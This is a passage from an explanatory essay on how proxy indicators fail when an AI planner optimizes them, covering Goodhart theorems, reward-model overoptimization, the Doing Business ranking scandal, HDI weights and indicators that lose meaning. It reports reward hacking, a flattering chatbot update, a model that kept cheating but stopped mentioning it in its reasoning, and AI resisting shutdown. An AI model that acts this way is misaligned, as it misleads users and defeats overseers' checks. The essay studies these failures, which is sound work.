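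*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information people would have to give a very capable system before a fixed proxy became safe. The amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the system needs to know about. That number is large because most of those outcomes will turn out to be unattainable. For a system that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

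This estimate depends on the assumption that people's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about their opinion of others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that this wouldn't help much, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Human values may be more regular than either version allows, because someone who objects to a crash at one junction will object to a crash at any other.

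### When the highest scores are mostly error

Forecasts and surveys contain errors as well as omissions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

A planner looks at many options and keeps those with the highest M. An option can score highly because it is good or because its error is large, and how much each contributes depends on how common very large errors are. Such errors almost never occur if errors follow a bell curve, but if errors are heavy-tailed, they are just common enough to affect which options the planner keeps.

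When a measure's errors follow a bell curve, choosing by the measure can keep improving the goal as scores rise. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formula for this case. If the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, each extra point on a high score comes with about 0.8 more points of the goal, however high the score.

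Heavy-tailed errors can reverse this. Suppose a planner drafts 10,000 plans. The true worth of 9,900 of them is spread evenly from 0 to just under 10, and the indicator measures it exactly. The other 100 are worthless, but each contains something that inflates its score, such as a drug that makes people answer 9 to any survey. All 100 score at least 5. Twenty-five of them score at least 10, four score at least 25, and one scores 50.

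| Plans the panel keeps | Average true worth |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5.0 |
| The 1,000 with the highest scores | 9.2 |
| The 100 with the highest scores | 7.4 |
| The 25 with the highest scores | 0 |

Across all 10,000 plans, the correlation between score and worth is 0.93, so anyone who tested the indicator on a random sample would probably think it excellent. The indicator is a good guide for a panel that keeps a tenth of the plans, but it is useless for finding the very best.

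In this example, all the inflated scores belong to bad plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider heavy-tailed errors that are equally common among good and bad options. With such errors, if true value has an upper and a lower limit, the very highest-scoring options are no better on average than options picked at random. The outcome is worst when the largest errors belong to the worst options. True value can then fall without limit as selection gets stricter, even if the error averages zero for options of every quality.

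Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse another case, in which large errors tend to occur where the goal's value is low, and find that strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, so how errors relate to the goal matters as well as their size. The panel has some reason to expect this pattern, since the methods that would inflate satisfaction most, such as drugging people or hiding better lives from them, would also make life worse.

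El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, it may be counterproductive to keep less than the top 49 per cent. With 0.99, the limit is 14 per cent. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, a planner that shows the panel 40 drafts out of 1,000 would need about 0.9992, and a forecast of life in year fifty seems very unlikely to come close to that.

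Nobody can determine which pattern of errors applies. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that measuring the errors requires knowing the true goal, and people use proxies because they can't write that goal down. The paper concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and it considers the harmful pattern a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The theorems don't prove that the harmful pattern is the default, but the panel can't rule it out.

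### What the remedies require

One remedy is to make the planner keep every feature outside the measure unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that gains in a suitable proxy are then real gains. In Neth's example, beauty would stay at 3 and happiness would rise to 3.58. But the planner would have to protect features that nobody has listed, and a plan that transforms a society can hardly keep them all unchanged.

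People could instead change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true value gained by spending a little more of the world's resources on it. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, resources spent on beauty do four times as much good as those spent on happiness, so the proxy should include beauty. If the planner always trades between the most and least sensitive features and holds the rest fixed, it eventually reaches the best world.

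Neth objects that people would need to measure every feature and how much it adds to true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The planner must also work slowly enough for people to keep up. The milder version of the remedy, which doesn't hold the other features fixed, requires a planner that never wastes resources. A wasteful planner could do enormous damage for a tiny gain in the proxy, and people could be safe from it only by switching it off at once.

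Using several measures helps if their errors are unrelated, because a bad plan is then less likely to inflate all of them. For this reason, Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest research on combining measures. But several measures can all omit the same thing. The first theorem applies to income, lifespan and satisfaction together just as it does to income alone, so using more measures protects self-government only if at least one of them detects its loss.

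A planner can also search less hard. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as AI researcher Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Of the 10,000 plans, the highest-scoring one is worthless, but picking from the top tenth gives an average worth of 9.2 and a 3 per cent chance of a worthless plan.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result they call Goldilocks' law. Some proxy based on the information people can supply, however little, will improve on the starting point if the optimization pressure is low enough. But someone has to choose how low, and a panel that didn't know which plans were worthless couldn't tell that the top tenth was safe and the top 25 were not.

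Stopping early is the most practical remedy, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives one rule for when to stop. The paper represents the goal and the proxy as arrows and assumes that people know an upper limit on the angle between them. When a planner reaches a resource limit, it has to turn, and each further step raises the proxy by less. It should stop when going further would mean turning so far that the score on some goal within the permitted angle might start to fall.

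In Neth's example the true angle is 45 degrees. A planner that knows this and starts with 3 each of happiness and beauty stops at 3.58 of happiness and 3 of beauty, just before true value begins to fall. If people wrongly say that the angle is at most 10 degrees, the planner continues to 4.09 and 1.58, where true value is 5.67, lower than at the start. The panel would therefore need a sound estimate of how far its indicators diverge from what people want. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the method prevented every drop in true reward, but its caution sacrificed between 10 and 44 per cent of that reward on average, depending on the environment.

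Neth describes a simpler version, "chill optimization", in which people start with the best proxy they have and stop when life gets worse. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling, not the angles or sensitivities. But a panel voting on year fifty doesn't know whether true value will rise or fall, so stopping early can't help it decide how to vote.

Stopping early may help people who live through the plan, as long as enough of them remember life before it. They would also have to notice harms that develop slowly, and avoid blaming the plan for a war or an epidemic that it didn't cause. An AI system might also resist being switched off. A panel that relies on stopping early should therefore approve only stages short enough for people to remember life before them, and test the off switch before the first stage begins.

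## Dashboards, capability indices and AI systems under pressure to score well

Stopping early helps only if people can tell that life is getting worse. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano forecast that they would gradually lose this ability. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can use trial and error, testing hundreds of messages and keeping the ones that work. He can't test in the same way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because the outcome takes years and has no obvious measure. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects AI to become better at raising reported life satisfaction than at improving lives, and better at cutting reported crime than at preventing crime.

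At first, people notice when a measure stops tracking its goal, and they choose a better measure or add a rule. As the economy grows more complicated, these fixes become too hard for them, so they give the work to AI systems that are themselves judged by something measurable. AI systems used in policing might end up making citizens feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

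In the comments, he said he thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he imagined that the systems would kill nobody and their results would still look fine on video, but the real trouble would lie in facts too complicated for people to follow. The panel would face the same problem from its first vote.

### The vinegar diet

The history of mathematical planning is somewhat reassuring. The mathematician George Dantzig invented a fast method for solving a large class of planning problems, and in the early 1950s he used it to plan his own diet. He asked a computer for the foods that would make him feel fullest, measuring fullness by a food's weight minus its water. The answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his tables listed vinegar as having no water in it. He removed vinegar and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate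 sensibly. Over the following decades, businesses used such methods where they worked and mostly dropped them where they didn't.

But Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, and he knew enough about food to reject the bad ones. Christiano was writing about systems with no real precedent, which act with little supervision and run much of the economy. A reviewer of a nine-thousand-page plan may also miss an error like the vinegar in Dantzig's diet.

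Sceptics also ask why measurement should matter more than machine learning's other weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data. One answer is that better methods will probably fix the others, whereas training will always need some kind of score. Even so, AI systems might learn what people meant by a score instead of what it literally rewards. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought Christiano's half-broken world was unstable for a related reason. He thought people would use AI systems to repair the bad measures if the systems were fairly well behaved, and would soon lose control altogether if they had lost the power to make repairs.

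Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asked why people might fail to make the repairs. Companies and governments that gave up their systems that optimize for measures would fall behind rivals, and those who profited from the systems would lobby against regulation. Society might come to depend on the systems, and the systems might resist being changed. People might also honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong, since every clear measure would be rising. Rohin Shah, replying to Clarke, thought dependence and resistance mattered most. He also questioned Clarke's example of biased policing software, arguing that if it reduced crime and costs, it might still be better than biased officers. Clarke agreed that it sometimes could be. The panel should likewise compare a plan with what people would do without it, since people also pursue crude measures.

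### How far a score can be pushed

Chatbot developers already face a small version of the problem. They can't ask a person to judge every answer, so they train a reward model, a system that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a chatbot is optimized for higher and higher reward model scores.

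Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model to play the part of people. Its preferences counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The distance this moves the chatbot from its usual behaviour is

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

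and the true score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where an average answer scores 0, and α and β depend on the reward model. Taking α as 1 and β as 0.25 for illustration gives:

| Answers to choose from | True score of the answer chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000. The true score also rose and then fell when they trained the chatbot instead of selecting among its answers. It would have kept rising if the smaller models had made only random, bell-curve errors, so some of their errors were of a more damaging kind.

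Gao and colleagues got better results with larger reward models and more comparisons, and a larger chatbot did not exploit its reward model any more than a smaller one did. But they could see where the true score peaked only because they had a perfect judge, and the panel has no such judge for year fifty. The panel would also want to know how many people to consult, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the earlier work found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

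*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall when developers train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Longer answers are known to win approval, but correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning on a score that rewarded surface features of its answers. The score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, and the answers grew to the maximum length. In the second half of training, the score averaged 1.02, while a measure of whether the answers were right averaged 0.03. That measure neither fell nor improved, but someone watching only the surface score would have seen steady progress.

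A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the figures and released it, then withdrew it within days. The testers could tell something was wrong because they knew what a normal conversation was like.

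### Asking five judges

An obvious remedy is to use several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five and compared ways of combining their scores. Suppose all five models score a good answer at 3. Four score a bad answer at 2, but the fifth has a flaw that makes it score that answer at 12. The bad answer wins if the scores are averaged, by 4 to 3, but loses if each answer is judged by its lowest score.

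Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. When they chose the answer with the highest average score from the five reward models, the true score still peaked and then fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. It did not fall, even with 12,500 answers, when they judged each answer by the lowest score any model gave it, or when they subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the models. These two cautious methods ended with a true score about 75 per cent higher than a single reward model achieved. When the researchers trained the chatbot, they also needed a small penalty for straying from its original behaviour.

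The panel could copy this by getting forecasts from five independent systems and judging each plan by its worst forecast. The method works as long as at least one system does not overrate the plan. Coste and colleagues' five reward models were all trained on the same comparisons, so if those comparisons had left out something people care about, all five would probably have missed it.

### Work that can be checked

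Developers can avoid reward models where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that while a reward model reduces many human values to one number, an automatic check assesses only the final answer, not how the system reached it. A sound proof and a lucky guess with invented reasoning can therefore earn the same reward. The coding agents that passed every test with parts of their library missing exploited the same kind of weakness.

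Even so, AI has advanced fastest at work that can be checked. In recent tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

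This roughly matches the pattern Christiano forecast, though it concerns what AI can do, not what has happened to society so far. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI transforms society. If they are right, people will have more time to find bad measures, as Dantzig did. METR's results suggest that an AI adviser to the panel may be much better at raising the forecasts than at helping members judge whether they would want the result. Better judgment would help, but a system with excellent judgment could still pursue whatever its training rewarded.

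### A planner that sets taxes

The AI Economist comes closer to the panel's problem, because it chose a policy for a whole society. Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at Salesforce and Harvard presented it in 2020. In their simulation, workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses to earn coins. A planner sets income tax rates and shares the revenue equally. The workers learn by trial and error how to earn more for less effort, while the planner learns which taxes give the highest value of

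equality × productivity

The score is productivity, measured as total income, multiplied by equality, which runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. If total income is 1,000 and equality is 0.5, the score is 500. A tax that cuts income to 900 but raises equality to 0.6 scores 540, so the planner ranks it higher.

The planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher than those from a leading formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers learned to game the taxes by alternating between high and low incomes, so the planner had to learn taxes that worked despite this. The result is impressive for a world of wood, stone and houses, where a planner can damage little else. But even there, the planner's score left out the workers' dislike of effort. Multiplying income by equality was also a choice about values, since it makes a 1 per cent gain in either worth the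 same. Public indices involve the same sort of choice, and its effects are easier to see in the Human Development Index because more people have studied them.

### From capabilities to one number

Sen's capability approach distinguishes between people whom statisticians would ordinarily count as alike. A fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little and look the same in a survey of food intake, but the fasting person could eat. To measure capabilities fully, statisticians would have to count options that people never took.

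The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central capabilities, including health, play and a say in political decisions, and argued that everyone should reach a threshold level of each. Sen preferred to let public discussion settle the list. He was also sceptical of reducing capabilities to one crude number, but the economist Mahbub ul Haq persuaded him that only an equally simple measure could compete with GDP. The resulting Human Development Index was first published in 1990.

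Until 2010 the Human Development Index was the plain average of its three scores. UNDP then adopted the present formula, the cube root of their product, to make it harder for a country to offset a low score in one area with high scores in the others. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a plain average of 0.70, but only 0.62 under the new formula.

Martin Ravallion, an economist who was then at the World Bank, worked out what the new formula implied about the value of life. With income per head y, a minimum income m and life expectancy L, one more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as extra yearly income of

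y × ln(y/m) / (L − 20)

In Zimbabwe, income per head was $176, just above the minimum of $163, and life expectancy was 47. In the index, a year of life expectancy there was therefore worth 176 × 0.077 / 27, or about 50 cents of income per head. Zimbabwe could have lost a year of life expectancy and kept the same index if incomes grew by 0.3 per cent. With the same data and limits, a plain average would have made that year worth about $18. In Qatar, a year of life expectancy was worth nearly $9,000 in the index.

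UNDP's index implied that a year of life in Zimbabwe was worth 50 cents, an unintended result of a reasonable wish to penalise uneven development. The index multiplies its component scores, so when one is close to zero, as Zimbabwe's income score was, even a tiny rise in it has a very large effect. Defenders of the index replied that it was never meant to put a price on life, and that very poor people do need income badly. That is fair when people only read the index, but a planner that maximised it would act on the 50-cent valuation regardless of what UNDP had meant.

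### Pressure on the people who keep score

The World Bank's Doing Business reports show how governments can turn a ranking into a target. From 2003 the Bank compared countries by how easy their rules made it to start a firm, get a building permit or pay taxes. It later ranked them, eventually covering 190 economies. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia rise from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years, though its ranking was based on data from only Mumbai and Delhi.

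Some of the reforms behind such rises were real, but the index mostly recorded what the rules required, which often differed from what firms experienced. The economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the official times with those managers reported in the Bank's own surveys of firms. The official times were a poor guide to the reported ones, because firms in countries with weak enforcement often made deals with officials instead of following the rules.

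The Bank also came under pressure over its ranking. In 2017 it was asking member countries for more capital, and China, an important member, was unhappy with its position. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and found that staff, under pressure from senior leaders, had considered several changes of method, including adding Hong Kong's data to China's, before altering some of the answers behind China's score. China then moved from 85th place to 78th, its place the year before. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, denied putting pressure on staff. The Bank ended the reports in September 2021. Their successor, Business Ready, began in 2024 and publishes scores by topic with no overall ranking.

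An AI system that ran a country's clinics, schools and statistics office would have far more influence over its own score than China had over the score the Bank gave it. The system might not need to falsify anything. Bank staff looked for a defensible change of method that would produce the desired score, and an AI system could search through thousands of such changes.

### Thirty-one indicators

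The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP avoided a single score in its proposal of May 2026. Its dashboard has four components:

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gases |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, homicide |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 per cent, poverty |
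| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, young people not in work or education, natural assets |

The 31 figures give a much fuller picture than the panel's summary page, and they would show several bad futures that the three indicators miss. If the new towns made people lonely, one of the figures should rise. But none measures whether people can vote or remove those who govern them. The quality of institutions is measured by the share of people satisfied with their last experience of public services, and institutional capital by the share with confidence in the civil service. An efficient AI administration that nobody had elected or could dismiss might do very well on both.

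The group acknowledges that numbers cannot meaningfully capture violations such as torture, and wants qualitative monitoring and institutional safeguards alongside the dashboard. It also notes that several indicators arrive two to four years late and that the data on violence by partners cover only 2018. People it consulted warned against politically sensitive indicators and said that too much complexity could lead everyone to go back to using GDP.

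For this reason the group also wanted one or a few headline numbers, but its members could not agree on any. They described two options. One takes household income per head and adjusts it up or down for inequality. The other also reduces the result where health, the environment or something else falls short of a benchmark. Suppose income is $30,000 and the penalty for poor health is 20 per cent, which gives a headline number of $24,000. If income then doubles and health stays as poor, the headline number doubles to $48,000, so enough extra income can make up for the penalty. The group has not yet found weights for most of these penalties. It calls the equal weights of the Human Development Index "essentially arbitrary", but acknowledges that finding out people's preferences is hard. The United Nations has left the next steps to its member states in the General Assembly.

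### Designs that are harder to game

A dashboard without a total gives a planner no formula to maximise, but the panel's decisions to approve or reject plans still reveal roughly how it weighs the indicators. If the panel keeps approving plans that raise incomes but reduce trust somewhat, a planner trained on its approvals can learn how much loss of trust the panel will accept for a given rise in incomes, even if the panel has never stated this.

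Ruan and colleagues propose judging AI projects by six kinds of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They divide the total gain by the cost to get a "return on flourishing", but they also set stricter conditions. No kind of wellbeing may fall below an agreed threshold, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold up under other reasonable weights and measures, and feasible alternatives must not do better. In their example, a company brings AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. An ordinary business case would count this as a success, but their rule would require the company to redesign the jobs before going further.

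Nobody has tested this scheme, and the thresholds would be hard to set. Suppose the panel set a floor for each of the UN's 31 indicators, and each indicator had a 5 per cent chance of appearing to fail through measurement error alone. If the errors were independent, a harmless plan would have a 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80 per cent, chance of failing at least one. Lower floors would reduce these false alarms but let more real harm through. A planner looking for savings would also have no reason to keep any indicator much above its floor.

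Ruan and colleagues also suggest building flourishing into the goals of AI systems, but warn that their measure is not a ready-made reward. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also argue for AI that supports flourishing, but caution against treating wellbeing as one thing to maximise. They want individuals and communities to decide what a good life is and to be able to choose systems that suit them. This would protect variety better than any index could, as long as the systems did not also shape what people chose.

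The panel could also make neglect much riskier for the planner by keeping some of its indicators secret. Suppose a planner neglects 6 of the 31 things the indicators measure, and the panel checks 5 chosen at random after the plan is written. The panel has a 69 per cent chance of checking at least one of the neglected six, and if it draws a new five at each of three reviews, the chance rises to 97 per cent. The drawback is that citizens can't hold a panel to standards it won't publish. The panel could reduce this problem by publishing the full list of 31 and keeping only the draw secret.

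Developers also have to keep secret checks out of training. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that cheated on coding tasks and often said so in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for such reasoning, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. If developers train a planner on the results of the panel's secret checks, the planner may learn to pass those too.

Outside auditors can find altered data. WilmerHale did so at the World Bank, but only after staff had reported irregularities and years after the report on China came out. The panel would need auditors who could see the raw answers at any time and whose pay and careers did not depend on the planner or the government. They should also be free to report that something feels wrong even when every figure is good, as OpenAI's expert testers correctly did with the flattering chatbot.

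### What more indicators can fix

Adding indicators works well against errors that differ from one measure to another. A drug that lifted satisfaction scores might leave loneliness or trust unchanged, and the panel could investigate the mismatch. More indicators also protect anything that people can name and measure. For example, the UN's list lacks a measure of whether people can remove their government, and the panel could add one.

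They help much less with something that every indicator omits, as we would expect from the theorems about incomplete measures. They also don't determine how much loneliness a longer life is worth. The panel must also forecast each new indicator, and the forecasts may all depend on one model of what people in year fifty will be like.

The UN's expert group expects AI to affect every part of its framework and wants statisticians to keep revising the indicators as life changes. This works for a government that publishes a dashboard every year, but a panel voting now on outcomes fifty years from now would have to choose its indicators before anyone knew which ones needed revising.

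## Indicators that lose their meaning when lives and bodies change

An indicator may need revising even if nobody has tried to game it. When World Bank staff altered the answers behind China's ranking, outside lawyers could still find the original answers and compare them with the altered ones. But suppose children in the plan's new towns stop going to school because AI tutors teach them better at home. Average years of schooling would fall, but the indicator would no longer measure education. Secret checks and independent auditors wouldn't help, because every figure would be accurate.

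### What a valid measure requires

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes how psychologists test for this, using a method that goes back to a 1955 article by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. To test a satisfaction questionnaire, researchers start with some idea of what satisfaction is, check that people's answers to related questions correlate, and then check whether the scores fit what they already know about satisfaction. Part of the evidence for one widely used questionnaire came from 53 elderly people in Illinois. Their scores had a correlation of 0.43 with ratings from a long interview about how active they were and how far they directed their own learning.

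Alexandrova and Haybron think this is sound in principle, and compare it to how scientists refined the idea of temperature together with their means of measuring it. But they complain that in practice researchers rely on statistics and neglect the question of what wellbeing is. Two questionnaires might both correlate plausibly with money, health and friendship, but one might suggest that money matters more than friendship and the other the reverse. Correlations alone can't show which is right.

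The method also depends on background knowledge, and ours is about present-day lives. Researchers today would distrust a satisfaction score that didn't fall when people lost their jobs. In year fifty, losing a job might not be a misfortune, so researchers would learn very little from the same result.

Measurement invariance holds when a score means the same thing in two populations. Psychologists test for it in steps, as *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* does with a Dutch sample. They check that the same questions go together in both groups, then that each question contributes about equally in both, and then that equally satisfied people give the same answers whichever group they belong to. If the first check fails, the questionnaire may be measuring different things in each group, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance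 with the alignment method* warns against comparing their scores at all.

One common questionnaire asks whether people would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over. People who can edit their memories might take this as a practical question rather than one about regret. The panel can't run the test before it votes, because nobody in year fifty has answered the questions yet. The test also needs several related questions, but the panel's satisfaction figure comes from only one.

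### A life expectancy of 1,000 years

Because statisticians calculate life expectancy from a single year's death rates, it can exceed any age anyone has reached. If the yearly risk of death is the same at every age, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk. Medicine that stopped ageing and left everyone with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would therefore give a life expectancy of 1,000 years. The oldest person on record lived to 122, so nearly all of that figure depends on death rates at ages nobody has reached.

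In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) show how much such a figure depends on its assumptions. If everyone kept the risk of death that Swiss people have at 30, half would still be alive after 1,759 years. With the risk at age 8, half would survive for 10,395 years. When the researchers added a single cause of ageing, the mutations that build up in cells over a lifetime, the median lifespan fell to between 146 and 194 years. These mutations do most harm in organs such as the brain and heart, whose cells rarely divide.

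Damage of this kind might barely affect death rates while everyone was still under 100. Someone who started the plan's medicine at 25 would be only 75 in year 50, so statisticians could in good faith report a life expectancy of 1,000 that was 800 years too high.

At such low risks the figure is also very unstable. A disaster that killed one extra person in a thousand at every age would halve that year's life expectancy, from 1,000 to 500. In the panel's country today, where life expectancy is 81, the same disaster would lower it by about three years. This instability does no harm if readers treat the figure as a summary of one year's deaths, but the panel wants to know how long people will live.

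### Schooling and work

The Human Development Index scores schooling partly by how many years adults have spent in education, out of a maximum of 15, and partly by how many years a child starting school can expect, out of 18. Suppose AI tutors are so good that people need only three years of school. The two scores are 3/15 = 0.20 and 3/18 = 0.17, which average 0.183. Even with full marks for income and lifespan, the index would be

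(1 × 1 × 0.183)^(1/3) = 0.57

which is not far above Benin's present 0.515. A planner that wanted a better score would have a reason to keep people in classrooms they didn't need. Testing what people know would be an improvement, at least until they could look up anything instantly and it was no longer clear what knowing something meant.

The unemployment rate has a similar weakness. It is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who have work or are looking for it. If 5 adults in 100 have jobs in year fifty and one more is looking, the rate is about 17 per cent, which today would mean a deep slump. If that one person stops looking, the rate falls to zero. The rate would be the same whether the other 94 were living well on a share of what the machines produce or were destitute.

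### Health better than full health

Researchers often find the weights behind a QALY by asking people to trade length of life for health, a method Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues describe in *Time trade-off* (2013). Someone who thinks ten years with a bad back are as good as seven in full health gives the bad back a value of 7/10, or 0.7. Full health has a value of 1 by definition.

The top of the scale is already a crude measure. *Perfect health not so perfect after all* studied patients whose blocked heart arteries had been opened. It found that 32 per cent got the best possible score on the general questionnaire that NICE uses, but only 1.7 per cent did on a questionnaire about heart disease. Many of those with perfect scores on the general questionnaire reported problems such as tiredness.

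*Emerging Therapeutic Enhancement Enabling Health Technologies and Their Discourses* points out that health policy takes the normal human body as its benchmark. An enhancement that gives a healthy person a much better memory therefore adds no QALYs. Bates, Mateus and Clark (2022), in *Feeling Better Than Ever*, argue that nothing in the mathematics requires the scale to stop at 1 (full health). If someone would swap ten years of ordinary full health for eight enhanced years, each enhanced year is worth 10/8 = 1.25 QALYs.

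Removing the ceiling could ruin a health service. Suppose the enhancement costs £5,000 a year and gains 0.25 QALYs. That is £20,000 per QALY, which is below NICE's present range, but giving it to 20 million healthy people would cost £100 billion a year. Bates and colleagues warn that a service that followed its rules blindly could end up supplying enhancements instead of treating the sick.

The agency could instead redefine 1 as enhanced health. Today's full health would then score 0.8, and a treatment that saved an unenhanced person's life would count for less than one that saved an enhanced person's. Disability advocates already object that the QALY gives less value to saving disabled people's lives, and the same objection would apply to everyone who had declined the enhancement.

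Someone would also have to decide which changes are improvements. *Well-being and enhancement*, by the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane, defines enhancement as whatever raises a person's chance of leading a good life. The definition is sensible, but a panel could apply it to year fifty only if the panel already knew what a good life would be then.

### When the top of the ladder moves

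Many satisfaction surveys ask people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, but what people think possible can change. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) use American surveys from 1959 to 2008 to estimate the size of this change.

In 1959 the average American stood on rung 6.58. In 1964 another sample placed their lives of five years earlier at only 5.92. Part of the gap is faulty memory, since people interviewed twice in two weeks remembered their earlier position as 0.12 rungs lower than they had said at the time. Prati and Senik attribute the rest to a change in the ladder. If the bottom stayed where it was, each rung in 1964 stood for

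6.58 / (5.92 + 0.12) = 1.09

times as much satisfaction as in 1959. Linking such steps together, they find that the top of the ladder was about 2.4 times as high in 2008 as in 1959. Average answers showed no clear trend, but on this reckoning Americans had become far more satisfied.

The plan covers about the same length of time. If the ladder stretched by the same factor again, the forecast of 8.1 would equal 8.1 × 2.4, or about 19 on today's ladder, three times the present 6.4. But Prati and Senik acknowledge that the answers could be explained equally well by people getting used to better lives and feeling no more satisfied than before. In that case, 8.1 is only about a quarter more than 6.4.

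People can also lower their idea of the best possible life, which is the ladder's top rung. Ukrainians gave about the same average answer in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but Prati and Senik's correction shows a large fall. An answer of 8.1 could hide a loss too if the people of year fifty had lost sight of better ways to live. It also isn't clear that people want the top rung. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than a third of British adults shown the ladder wanted to be there.

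### Who counts as a person

All three figures on the panel's summary page are averages per person, so they depend on who counts as a person. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulations, software versions of scanned human brains that can be copied, sped up and deleted. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would owe to these and other digital minds if they were conscious. Such minds could soon outnumber humans, and they could have wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

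Suppose the country's 20 million humans stay at 6.4 on the satisfaction scale, and the planner adds 38 million digital minds that answer 9. The average becomes

(20 × 6.4 + 38 × 9) / 58 = 8.1

This is the entire forecast rise, and no human is better off. Counting digital minds can also make a plan look worse. At $350,000 per head, 20 million people produce $7 trillion a year. If statisticians also count 180 million digital minds in the same economy, GDP per head is $35,000, less than it is today.

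Lifespan is even harder to interpret. Shulman and Bostrom expect firms might often delete digital minds and replace them with newer versions, so very many lives would be short. They also note that a mind running on fast hardware could experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Suppose 200,000 humans are born each year who will live to 112, and firms start 1.8 million copies of digital minds each year. If each copy runs for a week at 1,000 times human speed, it experiences about 19 years.

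| Who counts, and how | Average lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 112 |
| Humans and copies, by the calendar | 11 |
| Humans and copies, by time experienced | 28 |

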